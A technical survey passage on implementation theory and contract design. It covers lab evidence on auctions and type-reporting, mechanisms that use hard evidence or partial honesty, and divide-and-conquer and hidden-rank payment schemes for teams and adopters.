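James Andreoni and colleagues ran second-price auctions in which bidders knew either only their own values or everyone's. Velez and Brown analysed the data from 300 auctions of each kind:

| | Own value known | All values known |
|---|---|---|
| Bids equal to the bidder's value | 68 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Auctions with the right price | 67 per cent | 37 per cent |
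| Average error in the price, last ten rounds | 1.0 per cent | 15.1 per cent |
| Winner's value as a share of the highest value | 98 per cent | 95 per cent |

The bidder with the highest value, or one with nearly as high a value, usually won in both cases. But the price was much less accurate when everyone knew the values, even after practice. Velez and Brown's theory would suggest this pattern, which is hard to explain if people simply avoid weakly dominated strategies, since bidding truthfully is dominant whatever the bidders know. The theory does not predict the direction of the error, however. Losing bidders tended to bid too high, which raised the price by about 7 per cent on average. Andreoni and colleagues attributed this overbidding to spite.

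The bad equilibrium was even harder to remove in the experiment by Brown and colleagues in which beginners could pose as experts. The first two payoff columns below show a beginner's dollar payoffs in the direct mechanism. The last column shows the effect of adding a third message, "decline to state", in another version.

| Beginner's message | Partner says "beginner" | Partner says "expert" | Partner declines |
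|---|---|---|---|
| "Beginner" | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| "Expert" | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Without the third message, a beginner earns the same by lying as by telling the truth, so both are dominant strategies. Everyone claiming to be an expert is therefore also a dominant-strategy equilibrium, and the critic's argument does not apply to it.

Brown and colleagues, who credit the result to Rafael Repullo, show that any mechanism with an equilibrium that achieves the employer's goal whatever the workers believe also has this bad equilibrium, in which all of them pass as experts. Suppose every beginner sends the message meant for an expert. A beginner's intended message is still a best reply, because it has to be one whether the partner is a beginner or an expert. The expert's message earns a beginner just as much, so nobody gains by switching.

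The third message can make the lie weakly dominated, but it had little effect on the subjects. When the messages had neutral labels, 16 of 24 workers in the direct mechanism chose the "expert" option in all ten paid rounds. With the third message available, 17 of 30 still did. The estimated rate of the workers' preferred equilibrium fell by 11 percentage points, but the drop was not statistically significant. Lying was costly only if the partner declined to state their type, which workers did less than 3 per cent of the time. The lie therefore cost a beginner about 5 cents on average, while workers typically earned $3.69.

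Payoff monotonicity does not fit this behaviour either. Beginners never earned less by telling the truth than by lying, so they should have told the truth at least as often. They chose the truthful option about 27 per cent of the time and the "expert" option about 68 per cent. One likely reason is that a beginner who posed as an expert normally raised the partner's earnings by $2. The workers may have lied out of kindness to each other, just as the losing bidders may have overbid out of spite. Such feelings can determine whether people lie when lying barely reduces their own earnings.

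## Evidence and a slight preference for honesty

Kindness and spite worked against the designer in these experiments, but a slight dislike of lying can help her, as can documents that agents cannot forge. Both undermine the assumption behind Maskin monotonicity that agents can send any message in any state and don't mind lying.

Under that assumption, an equilibrium survives any change of state that does not lower its outcome in any agent's ranking. Without the assumption, the equilibrium may break down if one of its messages becomes impossible to send, or becomes a lie that an agent would rather not tell. It may also break down if an agent can send something new, such as a document that did not exist before.

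### Claim, challenge and proof

Hard evidence is a document or demonstration that is available only in some states. In *Implementation with partial provability*, Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012) give the example of a pianist, who can prove that she can play by playing a piece. Someone who cannot play cannot prove that she is unable to, because a pianist could make the same random noises.

Suppose Leo owes Mia money, and an arbitrator wants him to pay £80 if he has savings and £20 if he has none. Leo and Mia both know which is true. Leo always wants to pay less and Mia always wants to receive more, so their rankings are the same in both states and the goal is not monotonic. Without evidence, no mechanism could achieve it, because Leo and Mia would play the same game in both states. But if Leo has savings, he can prove it with a bank statement, whereas he can't prove that he has none, because a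 statement can't rule out a hidden account.

A mechanism of Ben-Porath and Lipman's solves the arbitrator's problem in three stages:

1. Leo says whether he has savings.
2. Mia accepts his claim or challenges it. If she accepts, he pays the corresponding amount.
3. If she challenges, Leo may show a statement. He still pays the amount that matches his claim, and the arbitrator adds the fines and rewards below.

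| | Leo claimed savings | Leo claimed none |
|---|---|---|
| Leo shows a statement | Leo −100, Mia −100 | Leo −100, Mia +100 |
| Leo shows nothing | Leo −101, Mia +100 | Leo −101, Mia −100 |

After a challenge, Leo saves £1 by showing a statement, so he shows one if he has it. Mia therefore gains £100 by challenging a false claim and loses £100 by challenging a true one. A lie could save Leo at most £60 but would cost him at least £100, so he tells the truth. Nobody has to prove that Leo has no savings, because he could have shown a statement if he had any.

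The mechanism still works if Leo can forge a statement, provided that forging one costs him more than £1. The arbitrator can therefore handle any positive cost of forgery by setting the saving below it. But a small saving also makes revenge cheap. If Mia challenges a lie, Leo can withhold his statement at a cost of £1 and leave her £200 worse off. That is half a penny for each pound she loses, which is cheaper than revenge was for the buyers in the experiment by Fehr and colleagues. The arbitrator could deter revenge by raising the saving, but only if statements are expensive to forge.

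Ben-Porath and Lipman call a social choice function measurable if it selects the same outcome in any two states where every agent has the same evidence. When preferences are the same in every state, only measurable functions are implementable. If the designer can impose large enough fines, every measurable function is implementable in subgame-perfect equilibrium with two or more agents. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on how much the outcome matters to the agents, and the agents don't need to know one another's preferences.

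With three or more agents, arbitrarily small payments are enough, even in Nash equilibrium. A lone dissenter who disproves what the others say gets a small reward, while the outcome stays the same. However, this version uses an integer game and requires that agents can show all their evidence at once.

### Evidence monotonicity

A designer may be able to use differences in both evidence and preferences. Kartik and Tercieux (2011), in *Implementation with Evidence*, combine them by applying Maskin's idea to pairs, each consisting of an outcome and the evidence an agent submits. Let Uᵢ(a, e, θ) be agent i's payoff from outcome a in state θ after submitting evidence e, including any cost of producing it. A social choice function f is evidence-monotonic if we can assign each agent evidence eᵢ*(θ) that costs nothing in state θ, such that whenever f(θ) differs from f(θ′), some agent i, outcome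 a and evidence e satisfy

Uᵢ(f(θ), eᵢ*(θ), θ) ≥ Uᵢ(a, e, θ) and Uᵢ(f(θ), eᵢ*(θ), θ′) < Uᵢ(a, e, θ′).

Leo's preferences are an example of such a reversal. If he has savings, he would rather show his statement and pay £19 than show nothing and pay £20. If he has no savings, the first option is unavailable to him. Evidence monotonicity is necessary for Nash implementation when the designer wants nobody to bear a cost for evidence in equilibrium. It is also sufficient when there are three or more agents and, whatever the outcome, at least two of them would prefer a different one.

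The £1 discount matters because it rewards Leo for showing the statement. No reward could persuade him to show it if he were supposed to pay nothing when he had no savings and the arbitrator could not pay him. If he had savings but everyone agreed that he had none, he would already have his favourite outcome. The three-stage mechanism needs no such reward because it relies on subgame perfection to rule out his threat to withhold the statement.

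Limits on what an agent can prove also matter. Suppose preferences never change and the only evidence comes from an expert who has time to prove one fact. If two facts are true, she can prove either, but she could give the same proof if only that fact were true, and she would then have no evidence against the claim that both are true. The designer therefore cannot reserve a special outcome for the state in which both are true.

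Some evidence takes effort to produce even when it is genuine. Education can signal ability because abler people find it easier to acquire. Suppose an employer wants to hire the ablest worker at a wage equal to that worker's productivity, without anyone acquiring useless education. Kartik and Tercieux show that this goal is not implementable. If everyone's ability falls, the wage should fall too, but the only other change is that studying becomes harder, which gives nobody a new reason to deviate. The effort of forgery is more helpful because it arises only when the document is false, whereas studying always takes effort, so not studying is the easiest choice in every state.

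### A state and a document from each agent

Later work removed the integer game. In *Direct implementation with evidence*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2024) prove that a direct mechanism can implement every measurable function in Nash equilibrium, even if the agents randomise. Each agent names a state and submits evidence. Two agents are enough if they can show all their evidence at once.

In their example, a government must decide on a building project. It wants to allow the project if the threat to the environment is low, shrink it if the threat is medium and scrap it if high. A construction firm always wants as much built as possible, and an environmental organisation always wants as little built as possible. Both know the threat level, and the table shows what they can prove.

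| | Low threat | Medium threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | nothing | "not low" | "not low" and "high" |
| Organisation | nothing | nothing | "high" |

The government follows the firm's claim. We can measure the fines in units such that the decision is worth less than 1 to either party. Suppose the threat is medium. There are three kinds of lie to remove:

- The organisation claims "low". The firm can disprove this and collect a fine of 5 from the organisation, so the organisation avoids the claim.
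- Either party claims "high". Nobody can disprove this, but both would have had proof if it were true. The claimant pays 2 because the proof is missing. The missing proof also triggers a further fine, which is smaller for those who show more evidence, so both show everything they have. That evidence fully supports "medium", and the claimant can avoid the fine of 2 by switching to it.
- The firm claims "low". Only the firm has the document that disproves this. The organisation now says "medium", and the firm pays the further fine if it withholds evidence that should support that claim. It therefore shows the document. It also pays 1 because the two claims disagree about what evidence the firm should have, which outweighs anything it could gain from a larger project. It does better to say "medium".

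Only true claims remain, and nobody pays a fine.

The government in this example knows exactly what evidence each party should have at each threat level, but the outcome of a search for evidence is often uncertain. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (Banerjee and Chen, 2022) describes a lawsuit in which both parties know the true damages, but only the plaintiff knows whether she has found a document that rules out low damages. She finds it with probability 60 per cent if damages are medium and 40 per cent if they are high. When damages are medium, she can withhold the document a third of the time she finds it, so that she also presents it with probability 40 per cent. Her reports then look exactly as they would if damages were high, and nothing she could have found disproves the lie. Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception and prove that no mechanism can separate the two states,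 whatever the parties' preferences are.

A tiny change makes separation possible. If high damages sometimes produce a document that proves they are high, a plaintiff with medium damages can't match that pattern of evidence. The defendant can challenge her by betting on what she will present. Banerjee and Chen compare this to a bet on a card drawn from a deck, which pays $0.99 for red and loses $1 for black. On average, the bet loses half a cent with a full deck but gains about 1.5 cents if one black card is missing. Similarly, a party who knows that the claimed pattern is false can profit from challenging it, even if no single document exposes the lie.

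### Honesty that costs nothing

People may also prefer the truth when nobody can check it. Dutta and Sen (2011) study a very weak form of this preference in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*. A partially honest agent strictly prefers a true message to a false one if, given the others' messages, the truth leads to an outcome at least as good for that agent. If a lie would bring even a slightly better outcome, the agent lies.

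If there are at least three agents and one of them slightly prefers honesty, every social choice rule that satisfies no veto power can be implemented in Nash equilibrium, even if it isn't monotonic. The designer doesn't need to know which agent is honest. In a variant of the energy example, the authority wants oil if Alice is short-sighted and nuclear power if she is far-sighted, although only the bottom of her ranking differs between the two states. Each consumer announces a state, a fuel and a number. If at least two announce the same state and the fuel the authority wants in that state, that fuel is chosen. Otherwise, the consumer who announced the highest number gets the fuel they named.

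Suppose Alice is far-sighted, but all three agree to call her short-sighted. If Carol is partially honest, she will tell the truth instead, because one dissenter cannot change the fuel. Alice can then dissent too, announce the highest number and get gas, so the remaining agreement also breaks down. If everyone tells the truth from the start, nobody can change the fuel alone, and an honest agent has no reason to lie.

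A slight preference for honesty helps implementation for the same reason evidence does. Kartik and Tercieux treat a statement about the state as evidence that gives the agent no disutility if true and a slight disutility if false. An honest agent would rather say θ than θ′ in state θ, and the reverse in state θ′, even if the outcome is the same. This preference reversal makes every social choice function evidence-monotonic.

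Kartik and Tercieux credit Hitoshi Matsushima with the first work on this question. Dutta and Sen report that in his two 2008 papers he assumes every agent suffers a small loss from lying. In one, he uses small fines to implement every social choice function through iterated strict dominance, given complete information and at least three agents. In the other, he obtains a similar result for agents with private information.

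### Two agents and two rounds

Kartik and colleagues found a much simpler mechanism, which Leo and Mia could use without bank statements. Both report at the same time whether Leo has savings. Leo's report determines what he pays Mia. If their reports differ, he also pays the arbitrator a £100 fine. The table shows the case in which Leo has savings and Mia values honesty at a small amount h.

| | Mia: "savings" | Mia: "none" |
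|---|---|---|
| Leo: "savings" | Leo −80, Mia 80 + h | Leo −180, Mia 80 |
| Leo: "none" | Leo −120, Mia 20 + h | Leo −20, Mia 20 |

Mia's report has no effect on her money, so the truth strictly dominates the lie however small h is. Once Leo expects her to say "savings", he says it too, because he would rather pay £80 than £120. After these two rounds of elimination, only truthful reports remain. Leo doesn't need to prefer honesty for this to work, and small doubts about the state do not bring back bad equilibria here, though they can in sequential mechanisms.

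The design requires separable punishment, a way to hurt one agent without affecting the other. For every state θ′, there must be an alternative outcome x(θ′) that Mia finds exactly as good as f(θ′) in every state, while Leo likes it less than f(θ) in every state θ. A large fine on Leo meets this condition if Mia does not receive the money, and so does taking away his share of some goods. The condition fails if Alice and Bob must share one fuel, neither can pay and neither is ever indifferent between two fuels, because any change of fuel then affects them both.

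Leo must not see Mia's report before making his own. If he did, he would match it to avoid the fine, and Mia could get £80 by falsely saying "savings". A slight preference for honesty would not stop her from lying for £60.

### Can a designer count on honesty?

If Mia doesn't care about honesty at all, any agreement between her and Leo is an equilibrium. The equilibrium in which both always say "savings" pays her the most. The arbitrator therefore has to know that Mia is honest. If both are honest, he can assign the roles either way.

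Dutta and Sen's mechanism works even when the designer doesn't know which agent is honest, but it requires an integer game. They also prove a version for when one particular agent is honest with any positive probability. With only two agents, restrictions remain even if both are partially honest.

Having more honest agents does not make every simple mechanism safe. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in an earlier draft of the paper by Kartik and colleagues, consider three honest agents who each name one of three states. The designer follows the majority and imposes large fines if all three disagree. If the agents do not randomise, the only equilibrium is for all of them to tell the truth. But if the first state is true and they are indifferent between the outcomes for the other two, there is also a bad mixed equilibrium in which one agent names the second state and the other two choose at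 random between the second and third. Any agent who switched to the truth might cause a three-way disagreement, and the risk of a large fine outweighs a slight preference for honesty.

It may also be less clear what counts as the truth in a report of the whole state than in an answer about a bank account. The report includes other people's preferences, and an honest agent may not feel responsible for all of them. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2017), in *Treading a fine line*, assume that each agent wants to be truthful about some group of people that includes the agent. If each agent is left out of at least one other agent's group and any combination of preferences is possible, Maskin monotonicity becomes necessary again. For example, if Bob is the only honest consumer but wants to be truthful only about himself and Carol, he has no objection to falsely calling Alice short-sighted.

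Experiments suggest that honesty is common but not universal. When Gao and colleagues paid online workers a flat amount, two thirds were always truthful. If this rate applied elsewhere and people's honesty were independent, a random group of three would include at least one honest person 26 times out of 27, while a design that relied on one named person would fail a third of the time. The rate could be lower where a false message does not feel like a lie, as with the neutral labels in Brown and colleagues' experiment.

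In the two-round mechanism, Mia's report can cost Leo £100 but doesn't affect her own money. If she dislikes him, spite could easily outweigh a slight preference for honesty.

*Conditions for Stability in Strategic Matching* (2021) objects that partial honesty treats honesty as all or nothing, whereas experiments suggest people have a more nuanced view. It also describes a matching mechanism with a bad equilibrium that survives even when everyone is partially honest, because the liars still get better matches by lying. A slight preference for honesty therefore helps only if the designer first makes lying unprofitable.

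## Divide-and-conquer payments for teams and adopters

A principal can face a bad equilibrium even when everybody already knows the facts and the agents have nothing to report. Members of a team may all shirk because each expects the others to, and firms may avoid a new technical standard because nobody else has adopted it. The principal has to choose payments that rule out such expectations.

### A team of two

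Suppose Nora and Omar share a project. Working costs each of them 1, and shirking costs nothing. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.4 if only one does and 0.2 if neither does. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, so she can offer only a bonus for success.

If Omar works, Nora's effort raises the chance of success by 0.4, so a bonus of 2.5 just repays her for it. If Omar shirks, her effort raises the chance by only 0.2, so she needs a bonus of 5. The same is true for Omar.

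Suppose the principal promises each of them slightly more than 2.5. If both work, each earns about 1 on average after the cost of effort. But both shirking is also an equilibrium, because each earns about 0.5 and would earn about 0 by working while the other shirks.

The principal can remove this equilibrium by raising Nora's bonus to slightly more than 5, so that she works regardless of what Omar does. Omar can foresee this, so slightly more than 2.5 is enough for him. This is the divide-and-conquer method, in which the principal ranks the agents and pays each one enough to take part even if only those ranked earlier do. Guaranteeing that both work raises the expected wage bill from about 4 (0.8 × 5) to about 6 (0.8 × 7.5). Nora earns about 3 on average and Omar about 1, although they are identical and do the same work.

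Equal bonuses would cost even more. Both would have to exceed 5, because at anything less neither person would want to be the only one working. The wage bill would then be about 8.

Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, studied teams of any size. Let c be the cost of effort and p(k) the chance of success when k of the n agents work. Suppose there are increasing returns, so that each additional worker raises this chance by more than the last. The cheapest bonuses that guarantee effort are then just above

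c / (p(k + 1) − p(k)) for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1,

with a different agent receiving each one. Smaller bonuses would not work. If nobody were willing to work alone, universal shirking would be an equilibrium. If one agent were willing to work alone but nobody were willing to be the second, the team would be stuck with one worker, and so on up to the last agent.

Winter proved that the cheapest bonuses that guarantee everyone works are all different if and only if there are increasing returns. If the chances of success were instead 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 with neither, one or both agents working, Nora would need a bonus of 5 if Omar worked and only 2.5 if he shirked. The principal would have to offer each of them 5 to get both to work at all, and each would then work whatever the other did, so ruling out the bad equilibrium would cost nothing extra.

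Lecture slides with the same title, *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024), give an example with three agents whose costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The project is certain to succeed if all three work, and each shirker halves the chance of success. The optimal bonuses are about 8, 4 and 2 respectively. The principal has to multiply one cost by 8, another by 4 and the third by 2, so she saves a tiny amount by applying the largest multiplier to the lowest cost. The lowest-cost agent therefore earns about four times as much as the highest-cost agent, although their costs differ by only 0.002 per cent.

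The principal may not need this guarantee if the agents can agree on a joint plan. With bonuses just above 2.5, Nora and Omar are each better off if both work than if both shirk. Winter shows that equal bonuses at this lower level are enough if agents will leave any equilibrium that a group of them could improve on together.

The principal can pay even less by letting Omar see whether Nora has worked before he decides. With a bonus just above 2.5, he works if she has worked and shirks if she has not. Nora's effort therefore raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8, so she needs a bonus of only about 1.67. The expected wage bill falls to about 3.3, which is less than the principal would pay if Omar and Nora chose at the same time, even without a guarantee that both work. This scheme cannot be used if team members have to work in parallel or cannot observe one another's effort.

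### When agents make one another more eager

*Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) studies a broader problem in which a principal trades with several agents and each agent's trade affects the others. Segal asked what the principal loses if she cannot steer the agents to her preferred equilibrium, or cannot offer them different contracts. The answer depends on whether an agent becomes more or less eager to trade when others trade more. If agents become more eager, low expectations about how much others will trade can be self-fulfilling, as in the team. For this case, Segal showed that any contracts that guarantee the outcome the principal wants must win the agents over in a divide-and-conquer sequence, as *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) explains.

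The guarantee protects the principal but can harm the agents. One application in *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) is a monopolist who pays customers to promise not to buy from a rival. Suppose there are three customers, each of whom would gain 10 if the rival entered the market. The rival will enter only if at least two customers remain free to buy from it. The monopolist earns 7 from each customer if the rival stays out.

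The monopolist can pay the first customer slightly more than 10, which makes signing the best choice. The second could still get 10 if both remaining customers stayed free, so the monopolist pays the second slightly more than 10 too. With two customers signed, the third can't expect a rival to enter and will sign for almost nothing. The monopolist pays about 20 to protect profits of 21, while the customers together receive about 20 for giving up 30. They would be better off as a group if nobody signed, but the payments have removed that equilibrium. Only the third customer loses, since the first two are paid slightly more than they give up.

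### Whom to pay first

Nora and Omar were identical, so the principal could have put either first. The order matters more when some agents benefit others more than they benefit themselves. *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (Bernstein and Winter, 2010) shows how to choose it.

Suppose a developer wants a department store, a bookshop and a café to move into a new mall. Each would give up 100 by leaving its present site. The table shows how much the business in each row gains if another business also moves in.

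| | Department store moves in | Bookshop moves in | Café moves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department store gains | – | 5 | 10 |
| Bookshop gains | 60 | – | 20 |
| Café gains | 50 | 30 | – |

If every business expected the others to come, the developer could pay the department store 85 and the other two 20 each, for a total of 125. But if they all expected an empty mall, nobody would come. To rule this out, she has to pay one business the full 100. She can then reduce each later business's payment by what it gains from those before it.

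If she starts with the department store, then goes to the bookshop and then the café, she pays them 100, 40 and 20, a total of 160. In the reverse order, she pays the café 100, the bookshop 80 and the department store 85, a total of 265.

In general, the developer saves, for each pair of businesses, what the later one gains from the earlier one, so she would like the one that gains more to come later. Bernstein and Winter describe this as a tournament in which the department store beats the bookshop because the bookshop gains more from the pairing. The optimal order places each winner before the businesses it beats, unless the results form a cycle. In that case no order can match every result, and the developer chooses the one that gives up the least money.

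When there is no cycle, the extra cost of the guarantee is the sum of the smaller gain in each pair. Here it is 5 + 10 + 20 = 35, the difference between 160 and 125. For the same combined gain, the guarantee therefore costs less when the two gains in a pair are more unequal. If the bookshop and the café each gained 25 from the other, their combined gain would still be 50, but the developer would have to pay 5 more.

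Real malls do favour their large "anchor" stores, which occupied over 58 per cent of the leasable space but paid only 10 per cent of the rent in data that Bernstein and Winter cite. This fits the theory, but it does not show that the owners were paying to make the good equilibrium unique. The department store gains least from its neighbours, so it would also get the best deal if the developer simply relied on the good equilibrium.

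### Promises that depend on who else joins

The developer could avoid the extra 35 by promising to cover whatever each business loses by moving, given who else has moved in. No business would then worry about an empty mall, and if everyone came she would pay only 125. Chan notes that in most models of this kind, a principal who can make such promises can easily achieve a unique equilibrium at no extra cost. Guarantees to bank depositors rely on the same idea.

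Bernstein and Winter report no evidence of such clauses in contracts for over 2,500 stores in 35 American malls, perhaps because the clauses would be too complex. The promise also exposes the developer to a large bill if only some businesses come. It doesn't help with Nora and Omar, because the principal cannot observe who worked.

In theory, a principal can reach an efficient outcome by threatening everyone who refuses with the harshest possible consequence, so that each refusal matters. Segal proves that the inefficiency returns in large groups if each agent's reply has a small chance of getting lost, because some replies are then almost sure to be missing anyway and one more refusal has little effect.

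### When the order follows from a single number

Cycles cannot occur if links are mutual and agent i's gain from a link with j is vᵢθⱼ, where vᵢ measures how much i values the network and θⱼ measures how much j contributes to it. In each pair, i should come before j if vᵢθⱼ is less than vⱼθᵢ, or equivalently if vᵢ/θᵢ is less than vⱼ/θⱼ. The principal can therefore rank everyone by this ratio, starting with agents who value the network least relative to what they contribute.

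Chan shows that an agent's position in the network does not affect this ranking. An agent with many links benefits many neighbours but also gains from all of them, and the two effects cancel out. This contradicts the usual advice to give the best terms to the best-connected agents.

The ratio is an example of a weight in what Chan calls a weighted potential game. In such a game, whenever an agent i changes action, i's payoff changes by i's weight wᵢ times the change in a function Φ that is the same for all agents. Chan proves, under two further conditions on how agents' actions interact, that a principal should approach agents in ascending order of weight, even if she is moderately optimistic about which equilibrium they will play.

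Two firms deciding whether to adopt a standard illustrate the result. Adoption costs each firm 10, and each gains 6 if the other adopts too. A fully optimistic principal would pay them 4 each. With a divide-and-conquer contract, she pays one firm 10 and the other 4, or 14 in total. She could also make the intermediate assumption that the firms will choose the outcome with the highest Φ, which counts the shared gain of 6 once and subtracts both costs. The firms then adopt if the two payments total at least 14, for instance 7 each.

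A principal who believed this would still have to spend 14, so she may as well pay 10 and 4, which works whatever the firms expect of each other. Only a more optimistic principal could save money by giving up the guarantee. Chan's theorem also covers cases in which some agents' actions discourage others and cases in which agents have more than two options.

### Hiding the order

In the team example, Nora's bonus of 5 makes Omar certain that she will work, but she has no assurance that he will. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) shows that the principal can save money by keeping workers unsure of who comes first.

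If Omar thinks Nora will work with probability q, his own effort raises the chance of success by 0.2 × (1 + q), so he needs a bonus of 5/(1 + q). This is 5 if q is 0, about 3.33 if q is one half, and 2.5 if q is 1. Raising q from 0 to one half saves 1.67, while raising it from one half to 1 saves only 0.83. Giving both workers some assurance that the other will work is therefore better than giving all of it to one.

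The principal could toss a coin to decide whether Nora's bonus is slightly above 5 or slightly above 2.5, and tell only Nora the result. Nora works if her bonus is 5. Omar knows that she works at least half the time, so he works for 3.33. Nora knows that Omar will work, so she also works for 2.5. The bonuses total 7.08 on average instead of 7.5.

Omar's bonus can be random too. Suppose the principal chooses one of these three pairs with equal probability and tells each worker only their own bonus:

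| | Nora's bonus | Omar's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Pair 2 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Pair 3 | 3.33 | 2.5 |

Nora works if she gets 5. If Omar gets 3.33, there is an even chance that Nora got 5, so he works. If Nora gets 3.33, there is an even chance that Omar got 3.33, so she works too. If Omar gets 2.5, he knows that Nora got 3.33 and will work, so he works too. The average total is now 6.94.

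With longer chains like this, the principal can pay each worker almost exactly 3.33 almost all the time. The expected wage bill approaches 5.33, compared with 6 for the public contract and 4 without a guarantee. Halac and colleagues prove that this limit is optimal and that identical workers should receive the same bonus. In their model, unequal pay for identical workers is optimal only if the principal must make the contracts public.

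The method works because each further increase in assurance lowers the bonus by less. It would save nothing with the two firms adopting a standard. A firm that expects the other to adopt with probability q needs a payment of 10 − 6q, which falls at a constant rate as q rises, so a given increase in assurance lowers the payment by the same amount whichever firm receives the assurance.

When workers have different costs, secrecy can also change who earns the most. In Winter's example, where contracts are public and the three workers have almost the same costs, the worker with the lowest cost gets the largest bonus. When ranks are hidden, a worker with a higher cost gets a larger bonus, but it is smaller relative to the cost. The principal keeps workers with similar costs unsure of their ranks and reveals the order only when their costs are far enough apart.

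The savings disappear if workers can voluntarily prove to one another what their contracts say. Halac and colleagues suggest this may help explain why many American employers forbid staff to discuss pay. They also warn that transparency rules might encourage unequal pay if employers are trying to guarantee effort. The rules might still reduce inequality that comes from prejudice.

### Giving up the chance of a monopoly

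*Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (Yuan, 2026) removes almost all the cost of uniqueness without secrecy or unequal pay. In its two-agent example, effort costs each agent 200, and the project succeeds with probability 1 if both work, one third if only one does, and one ninth if neither does. Each agent needs a bonus of 300 to work if the other works, and 900 if the other shirks.

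One agent, say Nora, first chooses publicly between two contracts. If she chooses "collaborate", she and Omar each receive 303 for success. If she chooses "monopolize", she receives 906 for success and Omar receives nothing. Both agents then decide privately whether to work.

If Nora chooses to collaborate and then shirks, she earns at most 101, because the project succeeds at most a third of the time. She could have earned 102 by monopolizing and working alone. So if she chooses to collaborate, Omar can conclude that she intends to work. He then earns 103 by working and 101 by shirking, so he works. Nora foresees this and collaborates, because she also earns 103 that way.

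The table compares this with the other contracts for the same team. The first row has a second equilibrium in which both shirk.

| Contract | Approximate bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal bonuses, no guarantee | 300 and 300 | 600 |
| Public divide and conquer | 900 and 300 | 1,200 |
| Hidden ranks | 450 and 450 | 900 |
| Public choice of contract | 303 and 303 | 606 |

In larger teams, the principal ranks the agents in any order and gives all but the last a choice. If they all choose to collaborate, each agent i gets a bonus slightly above

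eᵢ / (P(N) − P(N without i)),

where eᵢ is the cost of i's effort and P gives the chance of success for each group of workers. If anyone chooses to monopolize, the highest-ranked agent to do so gets a large bonus and the rest get nothing. The ranking keeps several would-be monopolists from getting in one another's way. Yuan proves that no mechanism can guarantee effort in this sense for a total bonus equal to or below the sum of these fractions.

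The guarantee holds only if the agents repeatedly eliminate weakly dominated strategies and treat Nora's choice as evidence of what she will do next. A bad subgame-perfect equilibrium remains, in which Nora monopolizes because both agents would shirk if she chose to collaborate.

The margins in the example are also very small. If Nora collaborates and works but Omar shirks, she loses 99 on average, so she will prefer the 102 from monopolizing unless she is more than 99.5 per cent sure that he will draw the right conclusion. The principal can widen this margin by paying more. With equal bonuses of 450 and a monopoly bonus just large enough to deter Nora from collaborating and then shirking, she would need to be only about 67 per cent sure. But the total would then be the same as with hidden ranks.

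### Offers nobody else can see, and outsiders nobody can pay

Halac and colleagues assume that the principal can commit to a lottery over secret bonuses. Without such a commitment, secrecy can make divide and conquer impossible. Suppose the principal tells Omar that Nora will get 5, but can privately offer Nora any bonus. If Omar believes this, he will work, and Nora will then work for 2.5. The principal would therefore offer Nora only 2.5, so Omar has no reason to believe that Nora will get 5.

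Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, prove that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if offers are private and agents have passive beliefs, which means that an agent who receives an unexpected offer does not revise their beliefs about the others' offers. They apply the result to technology adoption, labour relations and legal settlements, among other cases.

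Another difficulty arises when the principal cannot contract with everyone who matters. Li (2025), in *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider*, considers cases such as that of a government that can subsidise a domestic firm but cannot use tariffs against its foreign rival. Suppose expanding would leave the firm 4 worse off than staying small if the rival stays in the market, and 1 worse off if the rival retreats. The rival will retreat only if the firm expands. A subsidy slightly above 1 is enough if the firm expects a retreat. But the firm may instead expect the rival to stay. It then remains small, and the rival does stay. To rule this out, the government has to pay slightly more than 4.

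The two firms compete, so each discourages the other from expanding. This would not produce multiple equilibria if the government could contract with both firms. It does when the government can contract with only one, because that firm's expansion makes its rival cut back, which in turn makes expansion more attractive to the firm.

When the firm can choose among many levels of output, Li's optimal contract may include intermediate levels that nobody chooses in equilibrium. These levels give the firm a reason to move away from each unwanted outcome. Ruling out those outcomes costs money, and a principal can sometimes do better by hiding the contract from the outsider. A hidden contract cannot influence what the outsider does, but the principal no longer has to pay to rule out bad expectations about the outsider's response to it.

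### Guarantees that cover every equilibrium approximately

Computer scientists who study contracts often settle for a fraction of the best possible profit if they can compute the contract quickly. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) surveys this work. The principal gives each agent i a share αᵢ of a reward f, which depends on who works. When f has diminishing returns, she can find a contract for which every pure equilibrium gives her at least a fixed fraction of the optimal profit, however many agents there are. This holds even if each agent can choose among many combinations of tasks.

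Part of the proof is a doubling lemma. To illustrate it, suppose agents only choose whether to work, and a group S works under the original shares. The principal then doubles every share and adds a tiny amount, and a different group S′ works. For an agent i who is in S but not in S′, the original share of what i added to S was worth at least the cost of effort, while twice that share of what i would add to S′ is worth no more than the cost. So i would add at most half as much to S′ as i added to S.

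With diminishing returns, the amounts that the members of S each add to their group total at most f(S). The missing agents would therefore add at most half of f(S) to the reward of S′, which gives

f(S′) ≥ ½ f(S).

If the original shares totalled a quarter, the principal kept three quarters of f(S). After doubling, she keeps half of a reward that is at least f(S)/2, so she gets at least a third of her original profit in every equilibrium. When one agent needs a very large share, doubling would leave the principal nothing, so the full proof uses a contract aimed at that agent alone.

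*Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to coarse correlated equilibria, in which agents' actions may be correlated but no agent would gain by committing to one fixed action in advance. These equilibria describe the long-run behaviour of many learning algorithms. When returns are diminishing, the paper's robustness theorem converts any contract with a good pure equilibrium into one whose coarse correlated equilibria are all as good, up to a constant factor.

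Their lifting theorem concerns only the best equilibrium. It shows that the principal can gain at most a constant factor by recommending random or correlated actions instead of a pure equilibrium. The theorem covers XOS rewards, a wider class for which a constant-factor guarantee against the worst equilibrium is impossible.

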